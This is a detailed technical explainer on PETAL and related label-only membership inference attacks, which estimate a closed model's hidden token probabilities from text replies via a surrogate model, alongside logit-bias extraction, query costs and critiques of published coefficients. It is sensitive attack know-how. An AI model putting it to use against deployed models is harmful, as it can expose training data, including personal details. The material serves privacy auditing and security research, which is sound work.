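# Estimating a language model's hidden token probabilities from its text output with a surrogate model

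## What an attacker sees when a model returns only text

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, then outputs one of them. Many companies sell access to such models over the internet but return only the text, so their customers never see the probabilities. An outsider can still estimate them. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called PETAL. The outsider asks the hidden model (the target model) for its next token at every point in a text and measures how close in meaning that token is to the one actually there. A formula fitted on a second, open model (the surrogate model) then converts this closeness into an estimate of the actual token's probability. PETAL uses these estimates to judge whether the text was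 in the target model's training data.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

These models are autoregressive, which means they produce text from left to right and each token depends on all the tokens before it. At each step, the model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

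The same machinery can score a text that already exists. Take the text up to some point (the prefix), look up the probability the model gives to the token that actually follows (the true token), move one token along and repeat. By the chain rule, the probability of the whole text is the product of these values:

$$\Pr(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A product of several hundred numbers below one soon becomes too small to handle, so practitioners take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A token's log-probability is zero if the model gives it probability one, and falls further below zero the less probable the token is. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens makes long and short texts comparable. Flipping the sign and exponentiating then gives the perplexity:

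$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a text opens with "The ferry left" and we want to score the next three tokens, "at noon yesterday". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Prefix | True token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry left | at | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| The ferry left at | noon | 0.2 | −1.61 |
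| The ferry left at noon | yesterday | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.01, so their log-probabilities add up to about −4.61. The mean is −1.535, which gives a perplexity of about 4.64. This means the model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 4.64 equally likely tokens. If "yesterday" had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would rise to 21.5, even with the other two probabilities unchanged. Because improbable tokens affect perplexity so strongly, an estimator that does well on predictable tokens can still get the total badly wrong.

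When the service returns only text, an outsider who wants the probability of "noon" after "The ferry left at" receives just a predicted token, say "seven". If the service always emits the most probable token (greedy decoding), "seven" must be at least as probable as "noon". The two probabilities cannot sum to more than one, so "noon" has a probability of at most 0.5. Its log-probability is therefore at most about −0.69, but the reply is equally consistent with −1.61 and −15. If the model had emitted "noon", the outsider would know that no other token was more probable, which in a vocabulary of 32,000 guarantees only a probability of at least 1/32,000. Narrowing these ranges requires information from outside the single reply.

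### Levels of access

Interfaces differ in how much they reveal about a model's token probabilities. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which studies how to recover a hidden prompt from next-token probabilities, considers levels of access ranging from the full distribution down to text alone. Someone who wants to score a given text needs to know how to get the true token's log-probability at each level.

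Anyone who downloads and runs an open model can read the log-probability of every token in a text in one pass, and so doesn't need to estimate them. But Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned the complete set of logits.

Some services return log-probabilities for the few most probable tokens at each generated position. An outsider can send a prefix and look for the true next token on the list. If the token is listed, its log-probability is exact, but otherwise the outsider learns only that it is no higher than that of the last token listed. The missing tokens are the improbable ones, which affect perplexity most. He et al. consider such lists insufficient for the existing attacks that rely on probabilities. OpenAI once let customers combine two settings to get log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt itself, so one request could score a whole text. Carlini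 et al. report that the company withdrew this combination in 2023.

A stricter service returns only text, but its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) is public. The attacker can therefore split the text exactly as the service does and identify the first token of the reply. He et al. call their setting label-only because the attacker sees only the generated tokens, for any input they choose. The term comes from work on classifiers, where the strictest interface returns the predicted label without its score.

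Without the tokenizer, an attacker can't be sure how the text was split into tokens. "Yesterday", for example, may be one token or two. The attacker has to use another model's tokenizer or work with whole words, and the positions they score may not match those at which the target model computed its probabilities.

### When token bias gives the numbers away

A service that hides its probabilities can still reveal them if it lets users bias individual tokens. A token bias is a number added to one token's logit before the softmax, usually to ban a word or to force one. Suppose the model emits "seven" after "The ferry left at", and an attacker raises the bias on "noon" until "noon" comes out instead. The smallest bias that works equals the gap between the two logits. If "seven" has a probability of 0.4 and "noon" 0.2, the gap is log 2, or 0.69. Measuring the gap for every token in the vocabulary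 determines all the probabilities, because they must add up to one. Morris and colleagues found each gap by binary search. Carlini and colleagues measured many tokens at once and, without seeing any log-probabilities, recovered logits to 18 bits of precision at 3.7 queries per logit. Where the interface also showed the top five log-probabilities, they reached 23 bits at one query for every four logits. After they disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Scoring text this way takes many queries: at 3.7 per logit, a vocabulary of 32,000 requires about 118,000 queries for one position, where PETAL needs one. Estimates are therefore useful to an attacker when the bias setting is missing, and also when it works but the text is long.

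### What the interfaces return in late 2026

OpenAI's interface has moved towards returning only text. Its developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists a setting that returns up to 20 of the most probable tokens at each position, and a token bias that runs from −100 to 100. OpenAI adds that support differs by model, particularly among the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI says that even where log-probabilities are available, an emitted token outside the top 20 gets the placeholder value −9999.0. Including that value in a perplexity calculation would make the result meaningless.

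The strongest models no longer offer log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) rules them out for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship released on September 3, in that day's entry. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request unless the reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers) is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that level, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. The wording implies but does not state that these three can return log-probabilities with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's release note for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which followed on November 17, does not make clear whether they can return log-probabilities.

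Customers encountered the restriction well before GPT-6. One poster, in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quoted the error message from GPT-5 series models. Another, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, said the restriction dated back to o1-preview, an early reasoning model. These are users' reports, but they agree with the official documentation.

OpenAI is retiring its older models that do not reason. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, one user confirmed that a request for 20 log-probabilities per position worked on GPT-4.1 nano. A list that a user posted in *Deprecation notice* gives October 23, 2026 as that model's last day and September 28, 2026 as the last day for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. OpenAI has set January 14, 2027 as the retirement date for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. He and colleagues tried PETAL on two closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct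 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. If OpenAI kept to the September date, nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct trial through its public interface.

Google runs an endpoint that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when he asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for log-probabilities through it, and he was told on Google's developer forum that the endpoint did not support them yet. This was the position as of December 2025, and it applies only to that endpoint.

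### Why an outsider wants the numbers

The main use is membership inference, deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. Texts in the training data are called members, and other texts are called non-members. Training raises the log-probability of the training text, so members should have lower perplexity than comparable non-members. The simplest attack computes a text's perplexity and declares the text a member if the perplexity is below a threshold. He and colleagues mention several people who might want to know whether a text is a member. A writer may suspect that a developer trained on her work without permission, and an auditor may want to check whether a model has really "unlearned" something. Attackers who try to extract memorised text, including personal details, can use the test to distinguish it from text the model made up.

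The signal that a text was in the training set is faint, because developers of large models typically pass each document through training fewer than three times, and the loss (the negative log-probability that training minimises) is nearly the same on training text and unseen text. Perplexity is also low for text that is simply easy to predict, such as a stock legal notice, whether or not that particular copy was in the training set. Researchers have therefore tried several corrections, all computed from log-probabilities. One subtracts the target model's perplexity from another model's perplexity on the same text, and another divides perplexity by the size of the compressed text. Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens.

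Two metrics recur in this literature. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, where a higher score means "more likely a member"; guessing gives 0.5. The TPR at 1% FPR (true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate) is the share of members an attack catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag only 1% of non-members. He et al. ran the plain perplexity attack, with real probabilities, on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, using WikiMIA, a benchmark of texts whose membership is known. The attack reached an AUC of 0.64 and a TPR of 6.2% at 1% FPR. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would catch 62 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members, while guessing at the same false positive rate would catch 10 members.

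An attack can have a higher AUC than another but catch fewer members at the strict threshold. In the same test, an attack that compares a text's perplexity with that of slightly altered copies had a better AUC, 0.66, but caught only 0.8% of members at that threshold, slightly fewer than guessing would. He and colleagues follow earlier work in holding that AUC matters more for copyright disputes and unlearning audits. That seems debatable, because someone who accuses a developer over a single book needs a low rate of false alarms more than a good average. The AUC of 0.64 obtained with the true probabilities is the benchmark for any estimate of them.

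### Shadow models and the surrogate

An attacker who cannot see inside the target model can study a substitute. Shokri and colleagues introduced this idea in 2017, in the work that first defined membership inference. The attacker trains shadow models to imitate the target. Because the attacker chose their training data, he knows which records each one was trained on, and he can train a classifier to distinguish those records from others by the model's outputs. He then applies the classifier to the target's outputs. The approach assumes that outputs for training records differ from outputs for other records in the same way in the target as in the shadow models.

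This plan is impractical against a large pre-trained language model because, as He and colleagues point out, an ordinary attacker can't afford to train even one imitation on a comparable amount of text. The attacker may also lack enough texts known to be outside the target's training set. Attacks that use only the text, without estimating probabilities, don't solve the problem either. He and colleagues tested three versions of one that perturbs the prompt and checks how far the model's continuation drifts from the real text, and got AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

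PETAL also uses a substitute model, but does not train it. The surrogate is an existing open model, and the attacker does not need to know what was in its training data. The attacker transfers to the target only the relation between how close a predicted token is in meaning to the true one and how probable the true one was, rather than a whole rule for spotting members. He et al. argue that this relation is similar enough in the two models to be useful. The attacker can fit it on the surrogate, where both quantities are visible. On the target, the attacker can observe only the closeness, and measuring it requires a predicted token at every position of the text.

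## Collecting one predicted token for every prefix

To score a text, the attacker splits it into tokens and sends the target model the first one alone. The model returns a continuation, and the attacker records only its first token. The attacker repeats this with the first two tokens of the real text, then the first three, until the prefix holds everything but the last token. "The ferry left at noon yesterday" might produce the record below, in which the predicted tokens are invented.

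| Prefix sent | Predicted token | True token |
|---|---|---|
| The | first | ferry |
| The ferry | was | left |
| The ferry left | at | at |
| The ferry left at | seven | noon |
| The ferry left at noon | on | yesterday |

The attacker never feeds a predicted token back to the model. If the model replies "seven" where the real text has "noon", the next prefix ends in "noon". Perplexity is calculated from the probability of each true token given the real text before it, and the first token of each reply comes from the model's distribution given that same text.

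A text of n tokens yields n−1 pairs, because nothing precedes the first token. He and colleagues' published algorithm runs over all n tokens, but they use n−1 in their cost estimate. The attacker knows every prefix in advance, so they can send all the queries at once.

### Why only the first token counts

He et al. argue for querying the model with each prefix of the real text, although sending the first half once and comparing the model's continuation with the real second half would take many fewer queries. In their toy example, "Donald Trump is a president" was in the training data. Given only "Donald", the model may guess "Duck" and go on to write that Donald Duck is a cartoon character. The wrong guess spoils the rest of the sentence, so a member looks like a non-member. If the attacker instead sends "Donald Trump" as the next prefix, the wrong guess affects only one position and the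 model can still predict "is" correctly.

The second token of the continuation comes from the distribution after "Donald Duck", but the perplexity of the text depends on the distribution after "Donald Trump". Each further token may also differ from the real text, so the errors accumulate.

He and colleagues checked this on Pythia-2.8B, an open model. They gave it the opening of each WikiMIA text and compared its continuation with the actual rest of the text, using semantic similarity and ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Members and non-members had almost the same distribution of scores.

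They also tested PETAL with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens from each reply. With four, the attacker compares the first four generated tokens, as a block, with the next four real ones and estimates the whole block's probability from that single similarity. The attacker then combines the block probabilities with the chain rule to get a rougher perplexity. As the blocks grew from 1 token to 16, the attack's AUC on Pythia-6.9B fell gradually for WikiMIA and for six of the seven parts of MIMIR. MIMIR is a benchmark whose members and non-members come from the training and test portions of the same text collection.

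The decline fits the argument about accumulating errors, but it could also occur because larger blocks give fewer measurements per text. At 16 tokens per block, the 32-word texts in He and colleagues' main experiments would yield only about three similarity scores each, too few for a good average even if errors did not accumulate.

The exception was the part of MIMIR taken from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, where the AUC rose as the blocks grew from 4 tokens to 16. He and colleagues suspect that the unusual make-up of these texts is responsible but leave the question open. One guess is that longer blocks help here because the papers contain a lot of LaTeX, the markup used to typeset formulas. A single LaTeX token, such as a bracket or a fragment of a command, has little meaning to compare, but a run of 16 may have more.

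Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, tested the same choice in a different attack. Their method, SimMIA, samples the next word many times after every prefix. They compared this with sampling whole continuations of the first half of each text, using Pythia-6.9B and WikiMIA and keeping the rest of the attack the same.

| Length of text | AUC, one word per query | AUC, whole continuations |
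|---|---|---|
| 32 words | 0.701 | 0.558 |
| 64 words | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| 128 words | 0.732 | 0.477 |

Whole continuations did no better than guessing at the two longer lengths. Scoring only the second half of the text may explain part of the loss, though PETAL keeps most of its accuracy under a similar restriction. Misalignment could matter more. If the attack compares words position by position, one extra word in the continuation shifts every later word out of position, even if the rest matches the original exactly.

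SaMIA, an earlier attack by Kaneko and colleagues, avoids this problem. It also samples continuations of the first half, but it counts the word sequences they share with the real text, regardless of position. Yi and Li measured its AUC at 0.624 on the same model with 128-word texts. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes another attack that samples whole continuations. This attack outperformed other text-only methods and tended to improve with more continuations.

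So later tokens can help identify members if the attacker collects enough of them. This doesn't contradict He and colleagues, who limit their claim to what an attacker can learn from a single query. Estimating token probabilities is a stricter task, though, because a later token comes from the distribution after a different prefix, no matter how many continuations the attacker samples.

### How the service picks its token

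The predicted token also depends on the decoding strategy, the rule the service uses to choose a token from the probabilities. He et al. tested three strategies on four open models. Greedy search always chooses the most probable token. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, here 0.95. Contrastive search scores the most probable tokens, here four, by weighing each one's probability against its similarity to the preceding text, which discourages repetition.

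Greedy output should be the most informative for an attacker who asks only once. Suppose again that after "The ferry left at" the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.4 and the true token, "noon", 0.2, with the remaining 0.4 spread over other tokens. Under greedy search the attacker always compares "seven" with "noon". If the service samples from the full distribution, the same true token can get very different scores by chance. The reply is "noon" one time in five, which makes "noon" look certain, and two times in five it is another token, possibly an unrelated one.

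PETAL also relies on the predicted token being probable, because a true token close to it in meaning is then likely to be probable too. He and colleagues point out that greedy search meets this condition best, since it returns the most probable token. A sampled token may have had a probability of 0.01, in which case a true token's closeness to it is only weak evidence that the true token is probable.

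| Strategy | Measure | Pythia-6.9B | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA2-13B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | AUC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Nucleus | AUC | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Contrastive | AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Greedy | TPR at 1% FPR | 4.9% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Nucleus | TPR at 1% FPR | 1.6% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Contrastive | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.2% | 5.4% | 1.8% | 3.4% |

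Greedy search has the best or joint-best AUC on every model, but its lead never exceeds 0.03. Random errors at single positions probably partly cancel out when the attacker averages over a whole text. He and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need to know which strategy the service uses, and as far as the AUC goes their figures support this.

At the strict threshold, contrastive search caught more members than greedy search on all four models, but the differences amount to very few texts. On Pythia-6.9B, contrastive search caught 20 members and greedy search caught 19. The largest gap was on OPT-6.7B, where contrastive search caught 21 and greedy search caught 12. The 32-word version of WikiMIA has 776 texts, about half of them members, so a false positive rate of 1% allows three wrongly flagged non-members. A few high-scoring non-members could therefore shift the threshold enough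 to produce differences of this size.

### What the queries cost

Services usually charge by the token, for input as well as output. The prefixes have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n−1, so the attacker sends

$$1+2+\dots+(n-1)=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens and receives n−1 output tokens. A text of 128 tokens takes 8,128 input tokens and 127 output tokens. The input grows with the square of the length, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 499,500. The attacker pays for the opening words again with every query.

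He and colleagues add input and output together, which gives (n−1)(n+2)/2, or 8,255 tokens for the 128-token text. They then claim that an attacker can cut the budget to a quarter of this, (n−1)(n+2)/8, and refer to their tests in which PETAL scored only half of the text. In those tests, however, PETAL scored the last half. The prefixes for the last m tokens are the longest ones, and their lengths add up to

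$$(n-m)+\dots+(n-1)=\frac{m(2n-m-1)}{2}$$

Scoring the last 64 tokens of a 128-token text takes 6,112 input tokens, about three quarters of the number needed to score the whole text. Scoring the first m tokens takes only m(m−1)/2 input tokens.

| Share of the 128 tokens scored | Input tokens, last part with full prefixes | Input tokens, first part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,568 (44%) | 496 (6%) |
| 50% | 6,112 (75%) | 2,016 (25%) |
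| 75% | 7,632 (94%) | 4,560 (56%) |
| 100% | 8,128 | 8,128 |

The claimed figure of one quarter would be correct for scoring only the first half of the text, or for cutting off the first half and treating the second as a separate text. In both cases, the model predicts each token from less context than it would have in the second half of the full text, so the attacker measures something different. Achieving the accuracy that He and colleagues report for half the queries therefore saves about 25%, not 75%.

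They give a price of $0.003 for attacking a 128-token text on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. This figure comes straight after the claimed reduction, so it probably refers to the reduced budget of about 2,064 tokens. In that case, the full procedure would cost about $0.012 and its last half about $0.009. An auditor checking 100,000 texts would then pay about $1,200 for the full procedure, compared with $300 for the reduced one.

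Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) report measured costs for newer models in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*. Their attack also keeps only the first word of each reply, but it sends 30 requests per word: ten with the plain prefix and twenty with other texts placed before it. They ran it on about 230 texts of 32 words each, with 7,898 positions to score. On GPT-5-Chat, this took 241,492 requests, including retries, and cost $266.80. A similar number of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $78.00. An attacker who sent only the plain prefix, once per position, would need a thirtieth as many requests, and they would be shorter on average. Each text would therefore cost at most about four cents on GPT-5-Chat and just over one cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

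### Working without the target's tokenizer

PETAL needs the target's tokenizer or some other way to see how the service splits text, and not every company provides one. Yi and Li therefore class PETAL as a "gray-box" attack, their term for attacks that need the tokenization or the token probabilities, and reserve "black-box" for attacks that use only generated text. Niu and colleagues define the two terms in the same way but list PETAL with the black-box attacks. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), which tests whether a model has seen a particular person or thing in training, also places PETAL in the most restrictive setting. He and colleagues, who developed PETAL, use "black-box" for attacks with access to the model's logits and call their own setting label-only. Because the papers use these labels differently, a reader comparing their results has to check what each attack needs.

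Yi and Li report PETAL results for GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as do Niu and colleagues. Both groups leave PETAL's entry for Claude Haiku 4.5 blank, presumably because they had no access to that model's tokenization.

With a borrowed tokenizer, some prefixes end in the middle of one of the target model's tokens, for example after "yester" when the model treats "yesterday" as one token. This fragment rarely appeared in the model's training, and the real perplexity doesn't include a probability for what follows it.

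SimMIA and the attack by Niu and colleagues both use whole words instead. They split the text with an ordinary word tokenizer and keep the first word of each reply. If the target model splits a word into several tokens, the word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The attacker gets an estimate per word, which can still rank texts but is not directly comparable with a perplexity per token.

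Yi and Li measured how using words instead of tokens affects SimMIA. Switching from words to visible tokens raised the AUC from 0.820 to 0.831 on GPT-5-Chat and from 0.853 to 0.870 on GPT-4.1 mini. But they also report an AUC of 0.757 for the word-based version on GPT-5-Chat with the same benchmark, and this unexplained difference from 0.820 is larger than either gain. The loss from using words is probably small for SimMIA. PETAL may be more sensitive because it takes only one reply per position, so it can't average out a bad one.

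### Getting a chat model to continue a text

A base model, trained only to predict text, continues whatever text it receives. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct also did this. Most commercial models are now chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. If a user sends "The ferry left at", a chat model may well reply with a question about which ferry the user means instead of continuing the sentence.

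Yi and Li get around this with a standing instruction that begins "Return ONLY the single next token from the text." It allows punctuation or one whole word and forbids spaces, quotation marks and extra text. The prefix follows in the user's message. Niu and colleagues use the same instruction.

The instruction makes the replies usable but changes what they measure. The model now computes its probabilities from the instruction as well as the prefix, and its chat training has also altered those probabilities. The attacker therefore learns which word the model gives when asked for the next one, which may differ from the word it would have predicted in the middle of a running text. The difference matters less for membership inference, which only requires that members still score higher than non-members. But an estimate of the model's perplexity on the text itself could be well off, and on a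 closed model the attacker has no true value to check it against.

Reasoning models make this worse because their first visible token depends on all the hidden reasoning before it, and the attacker usually pays for that reasoning again at every prefix.

A company may also replace the model while the attacker is collecting tokens. Yi and Li used fixed versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, but they accessed GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash through general names, which the provider can switch to a newer version at any time. An attacker who spreads the queries for one text over several days may get predicted tokens from two different models.

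## Turning semantic similarity into an estimated log-probability

After the queries, the attacker has a predicted token and a true token for every position in the text. The attacker estimates a log-probability from each pair as a linear function of the two tokens' semantic similarity, with the slope and intercept taken from the surrogate model.

### Why "like" is evidence about "love"

He and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with the sentence "We all love Donald Duck." The attacker sends "We all" and the target model returns one token. They argue that the model probably gave the true next token, "love", a higher probability if it returned "like" than if it returned "hate".

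The argument for this estimate rests on two premises. A language model tends to give similar probabilities to tokens with similar meanings, and the predicted token must have been fairly probable, or the model would probably not have returned it. If both are correct, a true token close in meaning to the predicted one was probably quite likely too.

The first premise goes back to *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2000), in which Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent had a neural network learn a distributed representation for each word, in the form of a list of numbers (a vector). Words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors, and because the network works with these vectors, what it learns about one word carries over to similar words. For example, training on "The ferry left at noon" makes that sentence more probable, and also makes "The ferry left at midday" more probable if "midday"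 has a vector close to that of "noon". He and colleagues rely on this effect but leave a theory of how well it should work for single tokens to future work.

It's easy to find exceptions. After "The ferry left", the words "at", "early" and "without" are all reasonable continuations but have little meaning in common. If the model returns "at" and the text has "early", the similarity is low even though "early" may have been quite probable. A word can also be similar but improbable. "Loving" is close in meaning to "love", but "We all loving" is ungrammatical, so the model should give "loving" a very low probability there.

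Memorisation can cause a third kind of error. A model that has memorised "The ferry left at noon" may give "noon" nearly all the probability and leave almost none for "midday". This does no harm if the attacker is scoring that same sentence, because the predicted and true tokens match. But if the text being scored has "midday" at this point, its similarity to "noon" will make it look much more probable than it was. The hypothesis can therefore only hold on average, and an attacker needs enough positions for the exceptions to partly cancel out.

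### Measuring how close two tokens are

The attacker measures closeness with an embedding model, a separate neural network that turns text into a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. He et al. use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model with 22.7 million parameters that produces vectors of 384 numbers. The attacker can run it on an ordinary computer, so this step needs no further queries to the target.

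The attacker embeds the true token $t_i$ and the predicted token $\hat t_i$, scales both vectors to length one and takes their dot product:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t_i,\hat t_i)=e(t_i)\cdot e(\hat t_i)$$

The dot product of two vectors of length one equals the cosine of the angle between them. Identical tokens have a similarity of 1, unrelated tokens usually have a similarity near 0, and the lowest possible value is −1.

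all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a sentence transformer, meaning that its developers designed it to compare whole sentences. PETAL gives it single tokens without the text around them. "Left" therefore gets the same vector in "The ferry left" as in "turn left". The embedding model also has to produce a vector for word fragments such as "yester", which have little meaning of their own.

He et al. repeated the attack with three other sentence transformers, each about fifteen times as large as the first. Niu et al. tested the same four in their own attack, which converts similarity differently, and added two older sets of word vectors, Word2Vec and fastText. The table shows both groups' results for Pythia-6.9B on the shortest WikiMIA texts.

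| Embedding model | Numbers per vector | PETAL: AUC | PETAL: TPR at 1% FPR | Niu and colleagues' attack: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.848 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 1,024 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 0.863 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | 1,024 | 0.65 | 4.1% | 0.865 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 1,024 | 0.64 | 5.4% | 0.863 |
| fastText | 300 | not tested | not tested | 0.809 |
| Word2Vec | 300 | not tested | not tested | 0.615 |

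The choice among the four sentence transformers hardly affects PETAL's AUC. The TPR varies more, from 3.9% to 5.4%, but with fewer than 400 members, that is a difference of about six texts.

The choice does matter if the embedding is poor. With Word2Vec, Niu and colleagues' attack lost most of its advantage over guessing. They don't explain why fastText did so much better, but it may be because Word2Vec has no vector for a word outside its fixed vocabulary, whereas fastText can build one from the word's letter sequences.

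Numbers are a problem for any of these models, because "7" and "8" may have similar vectors even though only one is the right answer to a sum. Niu and colleagues therefore switched to exact matching for numbers in MIMIR's mathematics problems. PETAL's published algorithm treats numbers like any other token.

### The algorithm

To convert a similarity of, say, 0.6, the attacker needs to know how probable true tokens typically are at that similarity, and only the surrogate reveals this. The algorithm that He and colleagues publish takes one text and works as follows:

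1. Run the surrogate on every prefix of the text. At each position $i$, record the log-probability $\ell_i$ that it gives the true token, and the token it predicts.
2. Calculate the similarity $s_i$ between the surrogate's predicted token and the true token. This gives one pair $(s_i,\ell_i)$ per position.
3. Fit a straight line to the pairs, with slope $\beta$ and intercept $\alpha$.
4. Query the target model with every prefix and calculate the similarity $s_i^{T}$ between its predicted token and the true token.
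5. Estimate the target's log-probability at each position by putting $s_i^{T}$ into the equation of the line.

He and colleagues call step 3 univariate linear regression. The usual method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Writing $\bar s$ and $\bar\ell$ for the averages of the surrogate's similarities and log-probabilities, the solution is

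$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2},\qquad \alpha=\bar\ell-\beta\,\bar s$$

Writing $\tilde p_i$ for the estimated probability of the true token at position $i$, step 5 then gives

$$\log\tilde p_i=\beta\, s_i^{T}+\alpha$$

Putting these estimates into the ordinary formula gives the estimated perplexity:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{PPL}}=\exp\left(-\frac{\log\tilde p_1+\dots+\log\tilde p_n}{n}\right)$$

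The attacker then applies a threshold, as in the plain perplexity attack.

The attacker takes only the slope and the intercept from the surrogate and applies them to the target. The two models can therefore split the text into different tokens, as long as the attacker calculates each model's similarities with that model's own tokens.

In their main experiments, He and colleagues used GPT-2 xl as the surrogate. They wanted a model that had not been trained on the Wikipedia texts that make up WikiMIA, because critics could otherwise suspect that PETAL was detecting the surrogate's training data instead of the target's. OpenAI trained GPT-2 xl on WebText, a collection of web pages that excludes Wikipedia.

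The line describes only true tokens, the ones a writer chose. A true token is probably more likely than a random vocabulary token with the same similarity, because it at least makes sense in context. An attacker therefore can't use the line to reconstruct the target's whole distribution. Its probability estimates for every token in the vocabulary could add up to far more than one.

### Two readings of the published coefficients

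He and colleagues publish the slope and intercept they obtained on WikiMIA for four open models. For Pythia-2.8B, the slope is 3.68 and the intercept is −0.65, and the other three lines are close to this one. But if we put these numbers into the algorithm as printed, an exact match gets a log-probability of

$$3.68\times 1-0.65=3.03$$

For an exact match, the printed line gives a log-probability above zero, which is impossible. That value corresponds to a probability of about 20.7. The line also gives a probability above one for any other similarity above 0.18.

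The numbers make sense if the horizontal axis is also logarithmic. The estimate would then be

$$\log\tilde p=3.68\,\log(\mathrm{sim})-0.65$$

The table compares the two readings.

| Similarity | Log-probability, as printed | Probability, as printed | Log-probability, similarity logged | Probability, similarity logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.03 | 20.7 | −0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 4.7 | −2.53 | 0.080 |
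| 0.3 | 0.45 | 1.6 | −5.08 | 0.0062 |
| 0.1 | −0.28 | 0.75 | −9.12 | 0.00011 |

We can apply both versions to the end of "The ferry left at noon yesterday". Suppose the target model predicts "at", "seven" and "on" where the text has "at", "noon" and "yesterday", with invented similarities of 1, 0.6 and 0.3. With logged similarities, the three estimates average −2.75, which gives a perplexity of 15.7. With the printed formula, they average 1.68, which gives a perplexity of 0.19. Perplexity can't be below 1, even for a model that predicts every token with certainty.

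The way least squares works is further evidence against the printed version. A fitted line always passes through the point whose coordinates are the two averages. Suppose Pythia-2.8B has a perplexity of 20 on these texts, and so a mean log-probability of about −3.0. The average on the horizontal axis must then be

$$\frac{-3.0+0.65}{3.68}\approx-0.64$$

An average cosine of −0.64 is not credible, because it would mean that the predicted tokens typically point in nearly the opposite direction to the true ones, even though every correct prediction contributes a 1. If −0.64 is instead an average logarithm, it corresponds to an ordinary similarity of about 0.53. This conclusion doesn't depend on choosing a perplexity of 20, since any perplexity above 1.92 would require a negative average cosine. The argument is exact if He and colleagues fitted one line to all the texts, and approximate if they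 averaged lines fitted to individual texts.

He and colleagues describe the data as a "semantic similarity-probability pair (log scale)", which could mean that both quantities are on a log scale or that only the probability is. Their algorithm takes the logarithm of only the probability.

Using the similarity minus 1 on the horizontal axis, instead of its logarithm, would also give sensible numbers. An exact match would still get −0.65, while similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 would get −2.12 and −3.23. The paper does not make clear which version He and colleagues used. The logarithm is more likely, since "log scale" hints at it, but it is worth checking the code they released on Zenodo (record 14725819) before reusing the coefficients.

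On that reading, the formula is a power law:

$$\tilde p\approx 0.52\times \mathrm{sim}^{3.68}$$

Halving the similarity divides the estimated probability by about 13. The similarity is at most 1, so the estimated probability is at most 0.52. If the target predicts every token of a memorised text correctly, the estimated perplexity is 1.92, even if the real one is 1.01. A correct prediction gets the same estimate whether the model gave the token a probability of 0.99 or 0.2, because a single reply contains no information about that probability.

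### Similarities at or below zero

Cosine similarities can be negative. In the formula as printed, a negative similarity gives a lower estimate, but an attacker who takes logarithms needs a rule for similarities at or below zero, where the real logarithm is undefined. He et al. don't give one. They say the similarity scores have a "high lower bound" compared with probabilities, so such cases may be rare in their data, but they don't report how many there are.

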